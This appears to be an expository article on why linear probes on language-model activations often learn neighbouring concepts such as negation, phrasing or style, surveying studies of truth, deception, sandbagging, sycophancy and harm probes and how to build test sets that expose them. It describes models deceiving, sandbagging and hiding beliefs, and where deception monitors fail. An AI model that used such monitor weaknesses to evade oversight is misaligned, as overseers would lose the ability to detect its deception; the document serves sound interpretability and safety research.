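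The number of training examples also affects what a probe learns. If the activations in the worked example have 4,096 entries and the class averages are estimated from only ten passages of each kind, errors in those averages make up most of *w*. The AUROC falls to about 0.83 against unrelated passages and 0.54 against siblings. The probe still does fairly well on the usual test, but its already weak ability to tell the target from its siblings has almost disappeared. With a thousand passages of each kind, the AUROC is 1.000 against unrelated passages and 0.66 against siblings. More data of the same kind removes the errors, but it can't raise the AUROC against siblings above 0.67.

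### A neighbour can get weight without adding accuracy

In the worked example, the probe gives weight to ecology because this makes the classes easier to separate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that, even in very favourable conditions, a probe can still use a neighbouring concept when the target concept alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

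The result concerns a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. It applies when the network is frozen, the target and the neighbour occupy separate entries of the activation, the target's entries alone separate the classes perfectly, and the data is centred on zero. The best classifier that uses only the target's entries has some training examples closest to its boundary. If the neighbour's entries can separate those few examples correctly, the max-margin classifier trained on all the entries will give the neighbour some weight.

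A max-margin probe can put weight on a neighbouring concept even when the target concept alone separates the classes. In an invented example, each activation has two entries, the first for the target and the second for the neighbour. The positives are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negatives are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The target entry alone classifies every example correctly, with the nearest ones 1 unit from the boundary. Weighting both entries equally puts all four points √2 (about 1.41) units away, so the max-margin classifier gives both entries equal weight, although the neighbour's entry has the wrong sign in half the examples. The result would be the same if 99% of the examples were at (3, −1) and (−3, 1), where that sign is wrong, because only the closest examples determine the margin.

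The result applies to logistic regression because, as Kumar and colleagues note, on separable data and under mild conditions it converges to the max-margin classifier if training continues forever. Regularisation or early stopping prevents it from fully reaching that classifier. The theorem also shows only that the neighbour's weight isn't zero, not that it is large enough to make the probe fire on siblings. The invasive-species collection easily meets the condition on the neighbour, since ecology matches the label in every example, including those near the boundary.

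### Strict superclasses and usual contexts

Ecology can relate to the target in two ways. It is a *strict superclass* if every example of the target is also an example of it, as every bird is an animal. It is a *usual context* if the target normally occurs with it but can occur without it. Gender is a usual context in Klein's study of surgeons and nurses, since there are male nurses and female surgeons.

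Whether ecology is a strict superclass of the target concept or only its usual context depends on how the builders define the target. If a positive is a passage about biological invasions as a process in nature, every positive is also about ecology. If any passage that involves an invasive species counts, an invoice for scraping zebra mussels out of pipes is a positive with little or no ecology in it.

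A probe that relies on ecology produces false alarms on siblings when ecology is a strict superclass of the target. If ecology is only a usual context, the probe also misses passages that contain the target without ecology. In the worked example, such passages (T = 1, S = 0) score 2×2 = 4 on average, and only 0.6% of them exceed the threshold of 20. Builders can test for both kinds of error when ecology is a usual context, but can test only with siblings when it is a strict superclass. The strength experiments needed passages with every combination of two properties, so they could not use pairs in which one property contains the other.

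Metaphor also complicates the definition. A business article may call a cheap foreign competitor "an invasive species". If the target concept includes only literal uses, the article is a negative example. An ecology probe would probably classify it correctly, but only because the article isn't about ecology, so it would be a poor test of that probe. It would be a good test of a probe that relied on the word "invasive". If the target concept is intrusion in general, the article is a positive example from outside ecology.

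Automatic descriptions of a network's features have the same ambiguity. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, lists one in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with labels from two language models. One label is "text related to invasive species and intrusiveness", and the other refers to invasive species and their ecological impact. A sparse autoencoder found this feature's direction without using labelled examples, so the feature isn't evidence about probes.

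### Fifty-five harm probes with the same negatives

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) uses a design similar to the invasive-species one, with "harmful" in place of ecology. The study trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 55 kinds of harmful request, including weapons, data theft and employment scams. Each probe had 10 positive prompts, and the negatives were 10 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. No negative was a harmful request of another kind, so "harmful" fitted every probe's labels as well as the specific category did.

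The average AUROC on held-out data was about 0.97, but the 55 probe directions were almost the same. Shah and colleagues found that a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the weight vectors at every layer except the second-to-last.

Suppose each of 55 probes had 6 units along a shared direction and 2 units along a direction of its own. The shared direction would then account for about 90% of the probes' total squared length. Reaching 95% requires a shared part more than four times as long as the specific part. When Shah and colleagues grouped the weight vectors by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broader categories of harm no better than chance. They also listed the highest-scoring words for some of the probes. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "Halifax", "spokesman"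 and "the". The only difference was that the weapons list had "terrorism" and the data theft list had "hardware".

If two probes have nearly the same direction, they rank prompts in nearly the same order, so the weapons probe would probably fire on many requests about data theft. This is an inference, because Shah and colleagues do not report running one category's probe on another category's prompts. The overlap was useful to them because they wanted a single direction for steering the model away from harmful answers, and steering along the shared direction did reduce successful attacks on Llama.

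They take the overlap as a sign that the model's representation of harm is close to one-dimensional. The choice of negatives could also explain much of the overlap. All 55 probes separate their positives from the same ten prompts, so any unusual feature of those prompts, such as style or length, would push every probe in the same direction. The shared direction might then mean "unlike an Alpaca instruction" as much as "harmful". Consistent with this, average accuracy fell from 0.90 on the original test data to 0.65 when the probes, combined into a single harm detector, were tested on harmful requests and harmless maths problems from other datasets.

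Abdelwahab and colleagues built their training data in nearly the opposite way. They generated each positive and its matching negative from the same sentence template, and varied the setting among workplaces, sport, politics and others. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. Because the two classes share their settings, subtracting one class average from the other cancels the effect of setting. In the worked example, if every negative were also a passage about ecology, S would be 1 in both classes, leaving w = 2v, and the usual test score would drop from 1.000 to 0.92.

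## What probes for truth, deception and harm turned out to track

Pairing sentences by template, as Abdelwahab and colleagues did, removes only those differences between the classes that the builders thought of. In 2023, two researchers also used closely matched sentences to train classifiers for truth, but few of the sentences contained a negation. The classifiers worked fairly well on new topics but mostly did worse than guessing when other researchers inserted the word "not".

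Later tests found failures in probes for deception and for harmful requests. A fall in score shows that a probe does not measure its target on the new examples, but not what it measures instead. Finding that out requires changing the suspected neighbouring concept while keeping the target fixed, or comparing the probe's scores with that concept directly, and only some of the researchers did either.

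### Truth and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wanted to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they filled a template from a table of facts. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" uses the number from hydrogen's row, while "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" uses one from another row. The true and false versions therefore had the same subject and nearly the same wording.

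Their test was stricter than a random split. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising which words go with true sentences about cities. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA 2 7B, two open models from Meta. Giving OPT a few labelled examples and asking it directly reached only 54%. (The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, but it read the same kind of activations.)

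When Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, its accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. It labelled about 70% of these sentences true, although only 49% were, and they suspected that it labelled any plausible sentence true. The threshold was part of the problem, since choosing a new one using some of the generated sentences raised the best accuracy to 71%.

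Azaria and Mitchell also list some sentences with their scores. Only two contain a negation, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and the classifier rejected both, as would a classifier that rejected every negated sentence.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifiers on LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and kept the best of ten for each dataset and layer. They then tested them on negated sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true. The ranges below cover three layers.

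| Subject | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after training on negations from the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes in the last column were also trained on the un-negated versions of the test sentences, and their accuracy was still poor. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the first probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences. They accept that more examples of negation would probably produce better probes.

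The size of the drop helps narrow down what that feature is. A classifier that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same answer, so if it was right about 82% of the facts, it would be right about only 18% of their negations. A classifier for "true and contains no negation", one of the candidates Levinstein and Herrmann list, would reject every negated sentence and be right about half the time. The observed accuracy on negated scientific facts, 37% to 41%, falls between these two, so the classifiers seem to have relied partly on something that is negatively correlated with truth in negated sentences.

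Other candidates on the list, such as "true and commonly believed", are harder to test. People must agree on whether a sentence is true in order to label it, so labelled collections contain mostly settled facts, for which truth and common belief coincide. "Caesar invaded Gaul due to his ambition" might separate the two, but nobody can label it with confidence. Mistakes in the labels make this worse. The scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly true. If such a sentence is wrongly labelled true, a probe for common belief will score higher on it than a probe for truth.

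### A probe that found the negation itself

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find truth without labels. CCS uses pairs of a statement, x⁺, and its negation, x⁻. It trains a probe whose output p lies between 0 and 1 to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

averaged over the pairs. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the sentences is true. The second term pushes the smaller output towards 0, which prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

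A perfect truth probe makes both terms zero, but so does a probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it. Burns and colleagues foresaw this, so they rescaled the activations of the two groups separately to give them the same average and spread.

The precaution did not work on LLaMA 30b. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes brought the quantity above down to between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50% because the method doesn't fix which end of the scale means "true". At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. At the fourth-last layer, the averages were 0.99 and 0.01.

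Only about half the sentences in each group were true, so these probes were detecting negation. This is much stronger evidence for a specific neighbouring concept than the drop in the supervised classifiers' accuracy, because Levinstein and Herrmann compared the probes' outputs with negation directly. At the eighth-last layer, the average outputs for the two groups were 0.39 and 0.60. The probes there satisfied the formula in some other way, which Levinstein and Herrmann did not identify.

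Later work on CCS tried to build this problem into the data. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) used harmful and safe statements instead of false and true ones, and tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Polarity means whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. One of the paper's datasets pairs statements with their negations, and "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones. A probe that detected only "not" would be about 53% accurate.

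In models with at least 2 billion parameters, probes on 52% of layers reached at least 62.5% accuracy on this dataset and a more varied one, and probes on 28% reached at least 75%. Detecting "not" cannot explain those results. In the smaller models, 19% of layers reached the 62.5% threshold and 1.6% reached the 75% threshold.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Their two measures of how consistently a probe treats opposite statements changed by 0.27 and 0.32 on average. The same measures differed by only 0.03 and 0.07 between the two ordinary datasets. The researchers conclude that the probes respond to the meaning of the negation.

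The control doesn't fully support this, because it removes the word "not" along with its meaning. It also doesn't rule out other neighbouring concepts. A harmful stereotype such as "Women are too emotional to lead" is also false and insulting, so a probe for falsehood or for insults could separate many of the same pairs.

### Probable text, association and a second direction

A truth probe may also be tracking how probable the text is, since true sentences are often likely ones. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between whether a statement was true and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it, and found 0.85 for statements about where cities are and 0.95 for Spanish translations. On such data, a probe that tracked only probability would still score well as a truth probe.

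Inserting "not" reverses the relationship between probability and truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is "France", which makes the sentence false. In the negated sets, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, so a probe for probable text would tend to rank false statements above true ones. Marks and Tegmark also built a set of 10,000 non-factual texts that end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Training a probe on these texts shows how well text probability alone can separate true statements from false ones.

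According to *How well do truth probes generalise*, a forum discussion of these datasets, truth probes on LLaMA-2-70B often work well on the negated statements. This is good evidence that those probes don't mainly detect probable text. But success on negations depends on the training sentences. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred to other topics and sentence types after training on both affirmative and negated statements, while probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

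One suggested cause of this failure is that the probe tracks a feature like "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated whether a sentence says Beijing is in China or is not in China. A probe for association would therefore be right about affirmative sentences and wrong about negated ones.

Their activation plots show a similar reversal for number comparisons. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". A feature such as "the first number is bigger" would produce this reversal, since it is present when the first kind of sentence is true and when the second kind is false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions agreed. The plots show which features could mislead a probe, but not which feature a particular probe used.

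Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a model with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

h ≈ μ + τ·g + τπ·q

where μ is the average activation for the topic, *g* is a general truth direction and *q* is a polarity-sensitive one. Moving from false to true changes an affirmative statement's activation by 2(g + q) and a negated statement's by 2(g − q).

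A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction w = 2(g + q). On negated statements, the average true statement then scores above the average false one by

2(g + q) · 2(g − q) = 4(|g|² − |q|²)

If *g* is longer than *q*, the probe still works on negated statements, though less well. If they are equally long, true and false negated statements get the same average score. If *q* is longer, the probe ranks negated statements backwards. As in the invasive-species example, the outcome depends on the squared lengths of the two directions, whatever the angle between them.

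The product τπ is +1 both for "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and for "Paris is not in France" (false and negated). So the direction *q* tracks whether a claim is true once any "not" is removed. This is nearly the same as what Marks and Tegmark call "close association".

To test the model, Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions on LLaMA-3-8B from all topics but one, and used the remaining topic for the test. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma and Mistral families and in Llama 2. (Separating the two directions also allowed them to build a more reliable truth detector.)

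This is the best-supported of the neighbouring concepts suspected in supervised truth probes, because Bürger and colleagues isolated its direction and showed that it reverses on topics that weren't used to find it. It probably also explains Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since a stronger *q* would push accuracy on negations below 50%. However, this is an extrapolation, because their classifiers weren't linear and used activations from a different model.

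### Deception and scores below 0.5

A statement can deceive without being false. For example, a seller who is asked whether a car has been in an accident might truthfully reply that it passed its inspection last week, leading the buyer to wrongly conclude that the car has had no accidents. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive in this way. Falsehood is therefore a neighbour of deception, and a deception probe trained on lies may track falsehood instead. Such a probe would not be expected to fire on replies that are misleading but true.

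Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained probes to separate honest from deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on test situations that included roleplays, an attempt to conceal insider trading, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. These situations differed from the training data, which consisted of simpler examples, such as responses under contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive.

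In 2026 an independent researcher exactly reproduced nine of Apollo's published AUROCs from its released scores. The researcher then trained new probes on five smaller open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of Apollo's datasets: 287 roleplays, 171 insider-trading dialogues and 932 sandbagging dialogues. Each probe was a logistic regression on the average activation over the response. Within a dataset, the mean AUROC on held-out examples was between 0.88 and 0.91.

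The researcher also tested each probe on the two datasets it had not been trained on. Five models and three training sets gave 30 tests, with a mean AUROC of 0.468. That mean is close to chance, but some individual results were far from it. Probes trained on roleplays and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 across all five models.

An AUROC of 0.157 means that a randomly chosen deceptive response scored above a randomly chosen honest one only about 16% of the time. The probe's scores are informative about the labels, but in the wrong direction. Multiplying every score by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.843, but it would also make the probe fail on roleplays, and nobody could know when to reverse the scores without labelled examples from the new situation. The 25 tests other than these five average about 0.52, so transfer was poor there too.

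The researcher suspects that the probes learned the style or format of each dataset. The roleplays are free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions. Within the sandbagging data, even the 1-billion-parameter model gave an AUROC of at least 0.99, which suggests that some easily detected feature separates the two classes.

But a difference in format between the datasets cannot by itself explain the reversal. If every sandbagging response has the same format, the format adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change how the responses rank. Some other feature must correlate with deception in the roleplays and with honesty in the sandbagging answers. No experiment identified that feature, so there is only weak evidence about which neighbouring concept these probes learned, despite strong evidence that they failed.

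The results also do not show that Apollo's probes are wrong. A smaller model may represent deception less clearly, and the small models were only reading responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, so they weren't deceiving anyone. Their activations also have a different number of entries, so the researcher could not run Apollo's probe on them and had to train separate probes on different data. Some datasets were small enough to make the results unstable. In an early trial with about 17 honest roleplays in the test set, the AUROC varied from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random split.

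Larger models do not remove the problem entirely. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested 13 models trained to state the opposite of their hidden beliefs, which were checked in their written reasoning. On these models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, partly because checking beliefs this way favours those that appear in the reasoning.

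The drop may have occurred because the probes had relied on signs of the prompt that led the model to lie. But training a model to hide its beliefs may also change how it represents them, so the drop alone is not enough to confirm this explanation.

### When the text gives the behaviour away

Researchers often get a model to sandbag by telling it to in the prompt, and the model may refer to that instruction while it reasons. A probe could score highly by detecting this text, even if it didn't detect sandbagging.

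*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested whether probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias depend on text that reveals the behaviour. Filtering out tokens that gave such evidence, such as system prompts and written reasoning, reduced the AUROC by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the setting. This kind of filtering is already standard in evaluations of monitors that read only a model's output.

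In a second test, the researchers trained models to behave in the target way without mentioning it. The probes' AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

Filtering changes the suspected neighbour itself, so a drop in accuracy after filtering is better evidence than a drop between two unrelated datasets. It is not conclusive, because filtering also leaves the probe with less information, and even a probe that measured sandbagging correctly might lose some accuracy. The test on specially trained models avoids this problem and suggests the same neighbour, though those models may differ from the prompted ones in other ways.

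This neighbouring concept matters most for monitoring when the text contains no sign of the behaviour. A deliberate wrong answer can have the same wording as an honest mistake, and a text monitor cannot then tell them apart. That is one reason to use a probe, but the sandbagging probes were close to chance in this situation.

### Harmful requests and the way people phrase them

Probes for harmful requests can also score well on a first test and then fail a second. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to separate a set of harmful prompts from a set of ordinary ones, such as Alpaca. Most of the probes were support vector machines. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two sets.

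Probes trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful sets were then tested on three new sets. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, but detected at most 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and at most 31% of those in HarmBench. One probe, on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, detected none of the HarmBench requests.

The probes missed most of the new harmful requests, but each new set contains only one class, so the results don't establish how badly the probes ranked harmful requests against ordinary ones. A probe might score HarmBench requests above Dolly instructions and still miss them all because both fall below the threshold. In that case, a new threshold would help.

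Wang and colleagues then ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned. In the first, they used a naive Bayes classifier on counts of words and short word sequences instead of activations. Its accuracy on the original test was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets, so the wording alone was enough to pass. This does not prove that the probes used the wording, since a probe for harmfulness would also pass.

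For the next control, Wang and colleagues built an adversarial held-out set by asking GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests as harmful, depending on the model and dataset.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless requests. Most of the false alarms disappeared, as the accuracies for probes with Alpaca negatives show.

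| Model | Source of requests | Harmful originals | Harmless edits | Paraphrased harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

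The last two columns give the strongest evidence that the neighbouring concept is phrasing. The requests in both are harmless and have roughly the same meaning, so a probe for harmfulness should classify them the same way. Rephrasing alone changed these probes' output for most of the requests.

However, some of the edited requests were probably odd English, because GPT-4o's instructions were to use harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Paraphrasing may have repaired the odd English, so the probes could have been reacting partly to odd text rather than to the pattern of a typical harmful request. The paraphrases may also have resembled ordinary instructions in several ways at once, so "phrasing" covers more than one possible feature.

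The probes also seem to respond to vocabulary. XSTest is a collection of safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of them. These prompts are natural English, so the oddness of the edits can't be the reason.

Other checks suggest that the failures did not come from one particular choice of layer, classifier or model. Probes trained on another harmful set caught fewer than half of the AdvBench requests at the first, middle and last layers. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine on the harmless edits, with accuracies of roughly 23% to 30%. Results were similar for models with and without training to follow instructions.

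When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on both the ordinary and harmful sets. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. Results on the harmless edits would be more convincing, because a model that relied on phrasing could also do well on the original sets.

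Shah and colleagues also used Alpaca prompts as the negatives for their 55 harm probes, so these results make it more plausible that much of the direction those probes shared came from how the prompts were written.

### What the failures have in common

In each case, the neighbouring concept was correlated with the target in the data used to build the probe, and the failure appeared when a new test set removed that correlation. How different the new examples looked did not reliably predict whether a probe would fail. Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers still worked when the topic changed from cities to animals, which replaced most of the words, but their accuracy fell below chance when "not" was inserted, which changed only one word. Testing a probe on unfamiliar data is therefore not enough if the neighbouring concept is still correlated with the target in that data.

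Almost all the neighbouring concepts here are features of wording: negation, typical phrasing, alarming words, or text that mentions the behaviour. In the terms used for ecology, these are usual contexts rather than strict superclasses, since a harmful request can have any phrasing and a true sentence can contain "not". The probes can therefore produce both false positives and false negatives. The harm probes flagged harmless requests with familiar phrasing and missed harmful requests from new sources.

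These studies may overstate how often the neighbouring concept is a feature of the wording, because wording is easier to test for. Researchers can insert "not" or paraphrase a request in seconds, but writing an honest response that resembles deception in everything but intent takes more work. Neighbours that differ from the target only in meaning may therefore have gone unnoticed more often.

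## How to build a test set that separates a concept from its neighbours

A passage can show whether a probe learned "invasive species" or "ecology" only if it is an example of one and not the other. To build a useful test set, researchers therefore first name a rival concept, then collect passages that fit either the target or the rival but not both.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models answered "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" followed by "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". In a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and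 261 contradicted it.

McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 sentence pairs for a test set called HANS. The shortcut, or a narrower version of it, gives "yes" for every pair, which is wrong for half of them. Four models that scored well on the usual test were almost always right when the answer was "yes". When the answer was "no", their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. The test set also needed the "yes" pairs, because without them a model that always answered "no" would have had a perfect score.

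The first step is to identify rival concepts that the probe might be detecting instead. One way is to look at the probe's mistakes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected images on which probes for visual concepts had wrongly fired. These false positives suggested that the probe for "building" relied on sky, and the probe for "car" on roads and buildings. Another way is to list every difference between the training positives and negatives. In the invasive-species collection, the differences include ecology, the names of plants and animals, the word "invasive" and the style of nature writing. Each is a possible rival, and no single kind of test example covers them all.

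### Sibling negatives

The most direct way to test whether a probe detects a superclass instead of its target concept is to use sibling concepts as negatives. For the invasive-species probe, these could be other topics from the contents page of an ecology textbook, such as food webs, pollination, nutrient cycles and migration.

Where a taxonomy exists, a program can choose the siblings. *Global and Local Entailment Learning for Natural World Imagery* (2025) describes a method for living things in which the program takes a species, moves to another genus in the same family, and picks a random species from it. The paper uses these species as difficult training examples, but the same method would work for a test set.

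A test set made of distant siblings can fail to reveal that a probe fires on a closer neighbour. If a probe meant to detect invasive species actually detects "species that do damage", it would still pass a test made of pollination passages, because it would not fire on them. To find closer siblings, the builders can split the definition of the target into parts and remove one part at a time. An invasive species is, roughly, one that people have moved outside its native range, where it spreads and does harm. A swarm of native locusts spreads and does harm, but people didn't move it there. Beavers that conservationists release in a valley where beavers used to live have been moved by people, but are still within their native range. Tomatoes in an Italian garden are far from their native range but don't spread by themselves.

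Siblings can reveal only false alarms. A probe with a threshold so high that it never fires would pass on every sibling, so the test set also needs positive examples.

### Positives without the usual context

If ecology is only the target's usual context, the builders can also test whether the probe misses positives from outside ecology, such as an invoice for removing zebra mussels from pipes. McCoy and colleagues mention a similar failure in image recognition, where a network that identifies monkeys accurately in typical surroundings may label a monkey holding a guitar as a human because guitars appeared with humans, but not with monkeys, in its training images.

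A probe that recognises the names of notorious species would still pass, because "zebra mussels" appears in the invoice too. The examples also need to be realistic. A sonnet about zebra mussels lacks the usual context, but a probe may miss it simply because sonnets are unusual. House surveys, court rulings and shipping regulations are better sources because invasive species come up in them naturally.

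### Crossing the target with the neighbour

A crossed test set contains all four combinations of target and neighbour: both, only the target, only the neighbour, and neither. If each combination has the same number of examples, the neighbour is uncorrelated with the target, so a probe that detected only the neighbour would be right half the time. Builders can also see which combinations cause false alarms and which cause misses.

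A fully crossed test set balances only the neighbours its builders chose, and each further neighbour with two values doubles the number of cells. A target and five neighbours make 64 cells, which takes 3,200 passages at 50 per cell. Crossing the target with one or two neighbours at a time is more realistic.

When the neighbouring concept is a strict superclass of the target, such as ecology, one of the four cells is empty because no example contains the target without the neighbour. Only siblings, which belong to the superclass but are not the target, can then distinguish a probe for the target from a probe for the superclass.

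The empty cell also makes it impossible to balance the whole set. Let *p* be the share of test passages about invasive species, *q* the share of siblings and *r* the share of unrelated passages, so that p + q + r = 1. Using 1 and 0 for the presence and absence of each concept, the covariance between target and superclass is

p − p(p + q) = p(1 − p − q) = pr

This is zero only if there are no positives or no unrelated passages. The fix is to compare the positives with the siblings alone and report unrelated passages separately. In the earlier example, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 against unrelated passages and 0.67 against siblings. Mixing equal numbers of the two would give about 0.83, which is too low for unrelated passages and too high for siblings. HANS avoids this problem because the shortcut applies to every pair in it and only the correct answer varies.

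### Minimal pairs and counterfactual edits

A minimal pair is two texts that differ as little as possible apart from one attribute. In a constructed pair, "Cane toads are breeding along the river in Queensland" is a positive, because people brought the toads to Australia. Changing "Queensland" to "Peru", where cane toads are native, makes it a negative. The topic and nearly all the words stay the same, so a probe that detected ecology or the name "cane toads" would get one of the two wrong. (A correct answer does require the network to know where cane toads come from.)

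In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made edits like this for ten language datasets, including film reviews and reading comprehension. Experts made small changes to test examples, usually so that the correct label changed too. Models' scores fell by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, editing 1,000 examples took only about one person-week.

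Gardner and colleagues use a stricter score, which counts a group of edited examples as correct only if the model gets every one right. A probe that ignored the difference between Queensland and Peru would have 50% accuracy on such pairs but would score zero on this measure.

An edit can also change the neighbour and leave the target unchanged, as Klein's edits do. The correct label then stays the same, so these pairs test whether the probe's output changes when it shouldn't.

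Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits tend to produce simplistic changes, and propose looser rewrites with more varied language. They wanted better training data for sentiment classifiers, but a test set made only of one-word swaps would be narrow in the same way. Editing can also leave traces. If all the positives come from real articles and the negatives are hand-edited versions of them, a probe might separate the two by the signs of editing. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) checks for this by training models to tell original sentences from revised ones. A simple precaution is to edit in both directions, so that each class contains originals and revisions.

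Gardner and colleagues add that passing such a test doesn't confirm that a model's boundary is in the right place. The same is true of every design here.

### Matched pairs with no named rival

Careful matching can still leave neighbouring concepts in a dataset, as it did in Abdelwahab and colleagues' datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. The researchers took 30,000 templates of one to three sentences from old books in Project Gutenberg and had GPT-4o write matched pairs from them across eleven settings. The datasets range from 8,296 examples (investigation) to 15,350 (envy).

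Abdelwahab and colleagues also removed pairs in which either example named the concept. For ambition, they removed pairs containing words that begin with "ambit" or "aspir", and for envy, words that begin with "env" or "jealous". A probe cannot succeed on these data by detecting those words, and it can gain little from sentence structure or setting.

However, the instructions required only that the negatives be irrelevant to the concept and leave out its opposite, not that they express a neighbouring concept. In one pair for envy, the positive narrator looks through someone's flawless selfies and closes the laptop with a suppressed sigh. The negative narrator admires a profile picture and leaves a heartfelt comment. A probe for unhappiness would classify both correctly. To rule out such a probe, the test would need negatives about people who are unhappy for other reasons, such as grief or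 boredom.

Some useful siblings appear by accident. One of the negatives for democracy is about a diplomat at the United Nations, so a probe that had learned politics instead of democracy would probably fire on it. Since politics was one of the settings, the democracy data should contain more such examples. But they aren't labelled separately, so the average accuracy doesn't show how the probe handled them.

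### Negatives that share the target's vocabulary

A keyword probe fires on certain words whatever they mean. To expose one, a test set can include negative examples that use the target concept's words in another sense, such as an "invasive" operation or the "invasion" of a country. Positive examples that avoid the usual words test whether the probe misses the concept when those words are absent.

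Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) automated the search for other senses in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares methods of detecting and controlling concepts in two Gemma models. For each of 500 concepts, GPT-4o-mini listed up to ten related words and looked for an unrelated meaning of each. It then answered an instruction using the word in that unrelated meaning. For invasive species, one of the words might be "plant", and the answer might be about a factory. Wu and colleagues call these texts "hard negatives" and used them only for evaluation.

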